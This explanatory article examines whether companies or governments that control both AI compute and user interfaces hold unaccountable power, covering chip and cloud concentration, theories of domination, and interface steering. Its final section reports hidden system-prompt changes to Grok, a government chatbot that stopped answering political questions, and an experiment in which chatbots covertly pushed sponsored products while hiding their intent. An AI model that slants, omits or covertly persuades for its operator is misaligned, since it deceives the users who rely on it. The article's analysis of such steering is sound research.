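# Joint Control of AI Compute and User Interfaces as a Source of Concentrated Power

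## The layers of the AI industry and who controls them

A company or government has joint control of AI compute and user interfaces when it sets the terms on which others can use both the computing power that runs the most capable AI systems and the products through which people reach those systems. Google is the clearest example. It owns more AI chips than any other company and runs Android, Chrome and the leading search engine. Competition lawyers and economists ask whether such a company can shut out its rivals. People who study the risks of AI ask more broadly whether a company or state that controls both could exercise power over everyone else without being accountable to anyone. Courts developed most of the available legal tools before the AI industry existed, in disputes over railways, telephone networks and operating systems.

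In the AI industry, "compute" means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An interface is the product through which a person uses a model, such as an assistant app, a phone's operating system, a browser, a messaging service or an office program. Businesses often use an API instead, which is a connection that lets one company's software use another company's model.

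### From the chip to the screen

The supply chain starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models, and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on the most advanced chips. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the last step, which joins the memory to the processor. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected these shares and attributes about 86 percent of the supply of AI processors to a single firm, evidently Nvidia.

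That last figure may be too high, because Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lower estimate. It counts chips in "H100 equivalents", meaning each chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100 processor. On that measure, Nvidia had sold over 13 million by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of a world stock of roughly 20 million.

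The chips go into data centres, where electricity is often the constraint. According to Akimitsu's figures, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, so companies that secured sites and power early have a lead that rivals cannot quickly close with money alone. Most AI chips belong to the "hyperscalers", the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. All five hyperscalers except Meta are also major cloud companies, which rent out computers to other businesses.

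Some of those tenants develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it. It puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not publish how it divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media.

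Interfaces are the last layer, and most of the big ones are older than the current models. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta built their phones, browsers, office programs and messaging services for other purposes and added AI to them later. The main exception is ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a new product in 2022. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September.

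### One request, step by step

Suppose someone with an Android phone asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to draft a letter to a landlord. The request first passes through Google's operating system, which controls which assistant opens when the person holds down a button and what the Claude app may do with the microphone or the contents of the screen. Through its app store, Google also decides whether most people can easily install the app. Google could block the request at this layer, or make Claude take a few more taps to reach than its own assistant, Gemini.

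The app turns the request into a prompt by adding Anthropic's standing instructions for the model and whatever the app has kept from earlier conversations. The user sees little of this. A telephone or internet company carries the prompt to Anthropic's servers. Encryption prevents the carrier from reading or rewriting the prompt, but the carrier can still block it or slow it down. The servers check the account, its usage limits and its country, and screen the text for misuse. Any of these checks can stop the request, and when demand is high the servers can make the user wait or offer a smaller model.

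Next, a chip has to process the prompt. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. The article draws on the company's S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. If the prompt goes to a TPU in one of Google's data centres, Google is at both ends of a request to its own competitor. Google then has a say in how much capacity Anthropic gets, how soon and at what price, though it doesn't choose the words of the answer. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

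The answer returns by the same route. Anthropic can filter it, the app displays it, and the phone may shorten it to one line in a notification. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML never handle the request. They exercised their control months or years earlier, when they decided whose orders to fill first. A government can intervene at any step carried out by a company it has power over.

If the user had asked Gemini instead, Google would have run every step from the operating system to the data centre, except the carrier's network. When a business uses Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, the cloud company hosts the model. Epoch AI points out that the developer may then lack operational control of those chips and be unable to switch them to its own research.

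### Joint control and its three forms

Joint control is one actor's power to set the terms of access to both frontier compute and a major interface. Companies gain it through ownership, long-term contracts, or a minority stake that carries commercial rights, and some of these give much stronger control than others.

Ownership is the firmest form of control. Subject to its contracts and the law, Google can move chips from cloud customers to Gemini, or give Gemini a better place on Android, without anyone's consent. Its parent, Alphabet, has said that around half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025, so each year it decides how much to keep and how much to rent to others, including rivals. Meta and SpaceX also own both compute and user interfaces. SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and with it the Colossus data centres, the Grok models and the social network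 X.

OpenAI is the main example of control by contract. It owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, mostly on long contracts. While those contracts last, OpenAI decides how its share of the chips is used. How secure that control is depends on the termination clauses, and a contract's announced value can be a very misleading guide to its security.

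Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is the best illustration, because both companies have filed its terms. According to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month from May 2026 through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total, but either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX was also training Grok 5, a competitor to Claude, at Colossus II, according to the same passage.

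The two companies have since expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini's account of Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings, puts the new price at roughly $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither company can give notice to end the first agreement until January 2027, or the second until March. Anthropic can therefore count on this capacity only until about April or May 2027, after which SpaceX could take it back. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that SpaceX could withdraw before the replacement capacity arrives. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic’s".

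SpaceX would lose revenue by leaving, though. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases among the causes. Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer.

Minority stakes are the hardest form of control to judge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft was an early backer of OpenAI. The shares matter less than the accompanying commercial rights to host the model, sell it and supply the chips. Microsoft had data centres, Office and Windows, but it lacked a frontier model to run in the data centres and offer through its software. Its arrangement with OpenAI gave it access to one without a takeover.

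How the partners in such a deal split the revenue shows which has more bargaining power, and the split can change. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but according to Epoch AI it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. Anthropic keeps more. It books all the revenue from Claude on its partners' clouds, pays for the compute, and reportedly gives the partners around half of the gross margin. Amazon has filled a campus in Indiana with about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, apparently all or nearly all for Anthropic's use. None of these investors has gained control of ChatGPT or the Claude app through these deals, but competition authorities have examined several of the partnerships.

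### Who holds what

The table describes eight companies as of late 2026. Its compute figures are estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, and the industry has grown quickly since then. The estimates come from Epoch AI, with those for Microsoft and Amazon as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

| Company | Compute | Models | Main interfaces |
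|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns about 5 million; its laboratory used about 1.6 million; rents out much of the rest | Gemini | Android, Chrome, Search, Gmail, the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Owns about 3.5 million; rents much of it out | Its own, behind the leaders; also sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Windows, Office, Copilot |
| Amazon | Owns about 2.5 million; rents much of it out | Its own, behind the leaders; also sells Anthropic's | Alexa, its shopping site |
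| Meta | Owns about 2.3 million; its laboratory used about 1.0 million; rents some more | Its own | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook |
| SpaceX/xAI | Used about 0.6 million, mostly its own; now rents capacity to rivals | Grok | X, the Grok app, the coding tool Cursor |
| OpenAI | Used about 1.7 million, nearly all rented | GPT | ChatGPT (1.2 billion weekly users) |
| Anthropic | Used about 1.2 million, nearly all rented | Claude | The Claude app, Claude Code |
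| Apple | Little frontier compute | Smaller models of its own; Gemini under contract | iPhone, Mac, Siri, Safari |

Microsoft and Amazon are stronger in compute and distribution than in models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the laboratories at Google and Meta as apparently much more advanced than theirs. Apple decides what hundreds of millions of people find on their phones, but it relies on other companies for frontier AI. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that Gemini would underpin the next generation of Apple's own models. Apple still does not meet the definition of joint control, because it can decide whether Gemini reaches iPhone owners through Siri but has no say over who else may use Google's chips.

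OpenAI and Anthropic have their own users and models but rely on other companies' data centres. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its three main cloud suppliers also invest in it, buy from it and compete with it, and that they may "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* of an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic had committed $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's.

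Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, which Anthropic will lease for about $125 billion over five years. The programme still depends partly on the same companies, because the partners offering finance include Google, with up to $20 billion, and Amazon, with up to $15 billion.

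Commitments this large also reduce a developer's freedom to leave a supplier. The total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) comes from the amended November prospectus and covers all kinds of purchases and leases, mostly for compute. However, Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of these commitments depended on a counterparty's financing, facilities or approvals, or included a right to terminate.

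### How concentrated each layer is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They take each firm's share of a market, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four firms of equal size score 2,500. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so one firm with half the market adds five times as much to the index as five firms with a tenth each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from the threshold of 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines.

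Akimitsu applied the index to the AI supply chain, with data as of July 2026. The right-hand column below is simple division.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (largest three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (largest three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
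| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The AI industry becomes more concentrated with distance from the user, and concentration remains high among some raw materials. China, for example, produces about 99 percent of gallium, a metal used in chips. Suppliers of such materials have power mostly because they can refuse to sell. Raising the price of an input has little effect if it is a small share of the product's cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add a tenth of one percent to that cost, but losing the supply altogether would stop production.

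No single firm controls every layer of the AI industry. Google comes closest, with its own chip designs, data centres, models and interfaces, but it still needs outside manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML's machines, to make leading-edge chips. ASML and TSMC do not offer an AI assistant or a phone operating system. It is somewhat reassuring that different firms control the most concentrated layers and the layers closest to the public.

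The low scores for the layers near the user are less reliable. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, drew about 66 percent of its traffic in July 2026, but ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, so OpenRouter's traffic is a poor guide to what the public uses. The cloud figure is more reliable, although it uses revenue as a proxy for installed chips. Adding the squares of the estimated shares of the world's chips owned by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta gives a similar score, roughly 1,200 before smaller owners are included.

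Counting model providers also treats them as independent of each other. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, objects that models which look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or route to users. For example, Claude and Google's Gemini are separate entries in a table of market shares, but Claude runs partly in Google's data centres.

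Akimitsu's tables also omit interfaces, and including them might change the gradient. Outside China, nearly every smartphone runs either Android or Apple's iOS, and a market with only two sellers has a concentration score of at least 5,000, even if they split it equally. By this measure, smartphone operating systems outside China are more concentrated than high-bandwidth memory.

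## When power is unaccountable, and what joint control might add

Economists use concentration scores as a rough guide to market power, which is a firm's ability to raise its price or lower its quality and profit from doing so. Customers limit that power by leaving. Suppose a firm keeps a fraction m of its price as margin and then raises the price by a fraction t. It now earns m + t from each customer who stays. If it loses a fraction L of its customers, the increase pays only when

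(1 − L)(m + t) > m, or L < t ÷ (m + t)

With a margin of 45 percent, a firm that raises its price by 5 percent gains as long as it loses fewer than one customer in ten. The same threshold applies to a cut in quality that saves the firm 5 percent of the price. But customers leave over a cut in quality only if they notice it, so a cut that nobody notices is profitable however small the firm's market share.

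Market power is an incomplete measure of what a company or government can do to people who rely on its AI. Power over people's important interests is unaccountable when they can't leave, object effectively or obtain redress. Unaccountable power comes in degrees and doesn't depend on charging a price, so the owner of a free assistant can have it, as can a ministry that sells nothing.

### Exit, voice and permission

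In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice", and noticed that exit can weaken voice. When the parents who complain most about a public school move their children to private schools, officials get fewer complaints and may even welcome the change. Something similar could happen with AI. A programmer who notices that an assistant has got worse can switch to another one in a minute, and users who haven't noticed then lose the benefit of the complaint the programmer would have made.

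In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Pettit (2026) counts a person as dominated when someone else can interfere in their choices more or less at will, whether or not that power is ever used. Interference means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out about the government. Even if the boss lets them say what they like at election time, they still speak by permission. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper who runs a business through an AI assistant depends on permission if the assistant's owner could close the account at will, however generous the owner has been so far.

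Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and it applies to the choices that matter for a good life in their society. It doesn't require complete protection. Trivial penalties may not matter, and social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful as well as law does. The definition of unaccountable power similarly covers only "important interests", since almost any company can affect somebody's trivial interests.

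In *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman (2018) takes up a related concern, how law can prevent "arbitrary and unaccountable control over basic infrastructure", from water to internet access. Frank Pasquale's 2017 review in Jotwell quotes Rahman's definition of infrastructure, which has three conditions: large-scale production favours a few firms (scale), many other activities depend on the service (necessity), and people who lose access become open to exploitation or subordination (vulnerability).

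Frontier compute easily meets the condition of scale. Necessity is harder to judge, because almost everyone managed without an AI assistant before 2022, but assistants will become more necessary if schools, employers and public offices build their procedures around them. Marciniak adds secrecy to the list, arguing that the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, outsiders can't see how it makes decisions, and nobody can get an effective review.

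Competition law used to look beyond prices and quality. According to Deutscher (2024), concentrated economic power was itself a concern in American law until the 1970s and in European law until the early 2000s. *The competition-democracy nexus unpacked* traces the belief that competition law protects democracy to the idea of freedom as the absence of domination, which Pettit defends.

### Two hard cases

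In a town with one electricity company, concentration is as high as it can be because no household can switch. Private companies own and run much of America's utility infrastructure. *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (Beecher, 2024) describes the independent federal and state commissions that regulate these companies to prevent abuse of monopoly power. If the local commission is strict, it sets the company's rates, hears objections and can order refunds. Households still cannot switch, but they have voice and redress, so the company has very little unaccountable power over them.

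Republican philosophers, who define freedom as the absence of domination, disagree about how much such rules must achieve. Frank Lovett holds that impartial rules are enough if they really constrain the powerful party. Pettit has argued that something must force that party to respect the interests of the people under its power. The two therefore disagree about whether strict but bad rules can prevent domination.

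Much also depends on who applies the rules. Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Exclusion and the Fight for the City*, points out that lax or captured public bodies can themselves exclude people, for example by failing to regulate water quality or by raising fees too high. A regulator with the same legal powers would find AI much harder to oversee than electricity. Inspectors can settle most disputes about what an electric company delivered with a meter and a voltmeter, but no instrument measures whether an AI assistant gave a fair account of two candidates for mayor.

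Suppose a company's assistant has 5 percent of a market of one billion people, and it quietly favours products from sellers that pay the company a commission. Users would go elsewhere if the company charged more, so a competition authority would probably find that it had no market power. Yet 50 million people are getting slanted advice, and they don't leave or complain because they don't know it is slanted.

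Pettit's account covers hidden steering by a company, since misrepresenting an option is a form of interference and the victim of domination need not be aware of it. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who objects to subordination instead of domination, would have more trouble explaining what is wrong with it. On Pettit's reading, Kolodny thinks subordination exists only between natural persons who notice the difference in power, and hidden steering by a company meets neither condition.

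Pettit requires the dominating party to know what it can do. If a model favours certain products because of a training accident its developer hasn't discovered, the harm may be just as great, but it isn't domination in Pettit's sense. The developer would also fail to meet Rahman's condition of scale, even though Rahman's *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* describes the power of internet platforms as "subtle and often hidden from view".

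A modest market share limits the damage. People with other assistants get other recommendations, somebody may compare them, and users can easily leave once they learn what the company is doing. The company therefore keeps its power only while the practice stays secret, whereas an unregulated monopolist would keep its power even after everyone had found out.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about joint control in particular, over and above the size of the companies, has five premises:

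1. Frontier compute is scarce and slow to build.
2. Whoever controls an interface decides which AI its users reach and what that AI shows them.
3. When different actors hold the two layers, each can refuse to work with the other, expose what it does, or replace it.
4. Joint control removes that check.
5. No other check fully replaces it.

If all five are true, one actor that controls both layers has more unaccountable power than two actors that control one layer each. It doesn't follow that the extra power is large, or that anyone will abuse it.

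#### Is compute really scarce?

The cost of running a model of a given ability falls steeply every year, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Someone who dislikes Google's or OpenAI's terms can therefore switch cheaply to a slightly older model. That is good enough for writing a letter to a landlord, but it helps less when a few months decide the outcome, as when a company has to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does. Open-weight models also need chips, and a service with millions of users will probably rent those chips from the same few cloud companies.

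Up to half of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 could be late, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists shortages of equipment and labour and delays in permits as obstacles. Research firms at an industry forum in October also cited the electricity grid, immature technologies and pressure on funding (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). Memory and packaging limit the supply of chips, and *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (eWeek, 2026) connects those bottlenecks to cloud prices and businesses' access to processors.

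The shortage may not last. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) reported in November that companies might defer hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. If demand for AI fell sharply after the current wave of construction, there would be plenty of chips to rent, and control of compute would matter much less.

#### Can't people just use several assistants?

Many people could keep Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on the same phone and switch between them, since installing another app takes almost no money or effort. This is a serious objection to the concern about joint control. However, a second assistant helps users catch a bad answer only if they ask both the same question, and people have little reason to check an answer that looks fine. The owner of the phone's operating system also keeps some control over all three apps.

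Switching gets harder as an assistant learns about its user. Stucke and Ezrachi note in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that OpenAI let users store standing instructions after they complained about starting every conversation afresh. The feature is useful, but it also gives users something to lose if they switch. The studies of steering in the next section provide some evidence on how far an interface changes what people choose and believe.

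#### Do separate owners check each other?

A cloud company can refuse to run a partner's model, and the owner of an interface can refuse to carry it. The interface owner can also test a supplier's model against others and publish the results. If the partnership breaks down, each company can look for another partner. None of this requires good motives, because a company may expose a partner's misconduct simply to protect its own reputation.

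Microsoft and OpenAI each acquired some ability to replace the other, but it took them years. Stucke and Ezrachi, writing mostly about events up to 2024, report the concern that OpenAI would be "incapacitated" if Microsoft withheld its cloud services. Microsoft's chief executive said that his company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". OpenAI has since rented computing capacity from more suppliers, and Microsoft now sells Anthropic's models too.

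Separate owners may also collude, or depend on each other so heavily that neither dares to object. A made-up example gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose an abuse needs the cooperation of both layers, and each owner would go along with it with probability q. If one company owns both layers, the abuse happens with probability q. If two companies decide independently, the probability is q². If their decisions have a correlation of ρ, it is

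q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q at 20 percent, separation cuts the chance of abuse from 20 percent to 4 percent if the owners are independent. The chance is 12 percent if their correlation is one half, and it stays at 20 percent if they are fully correlated. Shared investments, long contracts and fear of losing a major customer all raise the correlation. A government that can give orders to both companies also raises it, and has joint control regardless of who owns the shares.

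The sum also leaves out every abuse that needs only one layer. A company whose assistant takes secret commissions needs no help from its cloud supplier, which usually sees how much capacity the company uses but not what the assistant tells users. The supplier may never find out, and it has little commercial reason to look. Separation therefore protects other companies better than it protects the public. This is probably the argument's biggest weakness, and splitting Google in two would do little about many kinds of hidden steering.

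#### Isn't competition between integrated companies enough?

Joint control removes the check between the two layers, but several companies control both. If Google treats people badly, they can go to Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI. Barnett (2026) makes the fullest case for relying on this rivalry in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. Barnett argues that the large platforms compete as whole ecosystems, and that developers usually deal with several at once, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut a developer out. Barnett adds that partnerships with the platforms give small developers capital and computing power they could not otherwise afford.

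Barnett adds that leading technology companies often fall quickly. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived in 2007 and Android in 2008. This is good evidence that leaders can lose their position. But Apple and Google, which replaced them, still control the market for smartphone software nearly two decades later, so users may have to wait a long time for another change.

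Competition may also restrain companies less once users have settled in. According to Stucke and Ezrachi, Google kept Android open while it was attracting phone makers and developers, then tightened the terms once Android was dominant. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install its search engine and browser. Stucke and Ezrachi picture a competitive AI industry as having several rivals at each layer and no company at more than one. This seems too strict, since an integrated company can be cheaper or better without harming anyone. Rivalry between four or five integrated companies would still protect people against high prices and obvious failures. It would protect them much less against conduct they can't see, because they wouldn't know they had a reason to leave.

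#### What about courts, regulators, staff and the press?

Google is subject to courts and competition authorities on several continents. Its employees can refuse to build something, or can tell a journalist about it. In Europe it must also comply with the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. In *EU Big Tech Laws*, de Streel (2026) interprets these acts as an emerging form of public-utility regulation, meant to spread out and better govern the power of the largest technology companies.

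These checks have gaps. A court case needs someone who knows of the harm and can prove it, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Journalists usually need a leak. Staff can refuse to take part, but the company decides who works on what, and by Pettit's standard a restraint that the powerful party can lift at will is no protection. If a government has joint control, its own regulators are unlikely to stop it.

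Still, the fifth premise is weak, because hardly any safeguard fully replaces another. How much protection the replacement fails to provide matters more. A public inspector with the right to examine a company's data centres, models and interfaces could learn far more than a business partner would. Under such an inspector, Google might well be more accountable than two separate companies that nobody inspected, much as the regulated electricity company is more accountable than the small assistant with its secret commissions. The argument for separating the layers is strongest where public oversight is poor or nobody trusts the overseer.

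### Four cases compared

The table compares actors by what they can do without anyone else's agreement.

| Control | Example | What it can do alone | Main checks on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | A firm selling a tax-advice app built on another company's model | Mislead its own users | Its users, its model supplier, the app store, the law |
| Compute only | CoreWeave | Refuse or delay capacity, raise its price, favour some tenants | Tenants who rent elsewhere or complain to their own users; the law |
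| Interface only | Apple | Demote an assistant, limit its features, change how answers appear | Model suppliers that withdraw or reach people on other devices; the law |
| Both layers | Google | All of the above, and also run its own model on its own chips and put it in front of its own users | Other integrated companies, courts, regulators, staff, the press |

Unlike CoreWeave or Apple, Google could refuse to rent chips to a developer and demote its app at the same time, without needing a partner's consent. If CoreWeave refused to rent the chips, the developer would keep its app and users while it looked for another supplier. If Apple demoted the app, the developer would keep its chips and could still reach people through Android or the web.

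A company that controls both compute and user interfaces could also use one to win a dispute about the other. A developer that trains its models on Google's chips has reason to hesitate before complaining to a regulator about its treatment on Android. It might keep quiet even if Google never made or intended a threat. This kind of deference worries Pettit, although a developer that has other chip suppliers, as Anthropic does, risks less by speaking up. Google would also lose a large customer if it carried out such a threat, and whether that would be profitable depends on the economics of foreclosure.

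For the public, the main difference under joint control is the loss of an outside company that could object to misuse. When Apple shows an iPhone owner an answer from another company's model, that company knows what model it delivered and can object if Apple misuses it. Google supplies Gemini itself, so no outside supplier can object when Google misuses the model on Android phones.

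## Steering users through the interface

The owner of an interface decides what its users see, but this gives the owner power over them only if it changes what they buy, believe or do. Some methods of steering are visible, such as opening one assistant by default, while others, such as a private instruction to the model, are almost impossible for a user to notice. Since 2025, researchers have tested several of these methods on tens of thousands of people. They found large immediate effects, most of which had faded when they checked months later.

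### The default assistant

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp's search bar and gave users no way to remove it, though they could still open a separate chat with a competitor. According to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, the Italian competition authority began investigating in July 2025, a few months before Meta also moved to keep rival assistants off WhatsApp.

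Defaults work because most people keep what they already have. In an earlier case about Android, the European Commission concluded that preinstalling Google's search engine and browser gave phone makers less reason to install a rival and users less reason to download one.

An auditor can buy a few phones and check which assistant opens, but it is much harder to tell how many people would have chosen a different one. ChatGPT's success is good evidence that defaults aren't decisive, since OpenAI had no phone, browser or messaging service to launch it on. ICLE argues that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that established platforms can easily extend their dominance to AI. But ChatGPT launched before those platforms had a comparable assistant to preinstall, an advantage that newcomers no longer have.

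### Hidden instructions and the Grok case

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company adds to each request. It sets the assistant's tone, lists its tools and may rule out some subjects. The company can change it for every user at once without retraining the model, and users normally don't see it. In October, *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported an instruction that ruled out a subject.

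Expertise may not protect people from a hidden slant. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, discusses an Anthropic study in which experts followed an AI agent's secret leaning 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Lasser notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

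The best-documented political case is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt (The Decoder, 2025). The company admitted, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change.

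Users had found another political instruction in February. It briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased, and that users were complaining of a shift to the right.

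Musk also intervened openly. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The New York Times tested the broader pattern by running Grok with its old system prompts and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). xAI could clearly change what Grok said about politics, but it didn't fully control the direction.

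Outsiders can test published prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, used Grok 4's prompt as its neutral baseline. But the prompts don't show what a company changed in training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok in conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 took one straight away with 34 percent of strongly liberal users. The researcher couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the difference, and nobody can check now because Grok 3 is no longer available.

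The May incident was easy to catch because the change was clumsy. An instruction that biased answers only slightly, and only when users asked about the subject, could have lasted much longer.

### Ranking, omission and paid placement

On 29 September 2026 the American government launched a chatbot on America.gov. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, though it still debunked other claims. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentions speculation that the administration interfered, but the cause remains unclear. The problem may extend beyond this website, since ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers found major models likely to refuse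 to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

Users can see when a system refuses to answer, but nothing in an answer shows them that it left something out. To detect the omission, an auditor has to know what a complete answer would have contained. David Rand, a psychologist who has run several of the main experiments on AI persuasion, warns in remarks published by AIhub that even accurate arguments "can still mislead by omission".

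The best experiment on steering by ranking and omission concerns shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. They designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop.

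| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

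The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted, with participants who noticed no bias counted as zero. The order of the books alone made little difference, but letting the model argue for the sponsored books was effective. It did this largely by making the other books sound less appealing. The two tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so this finding is only a correlation.

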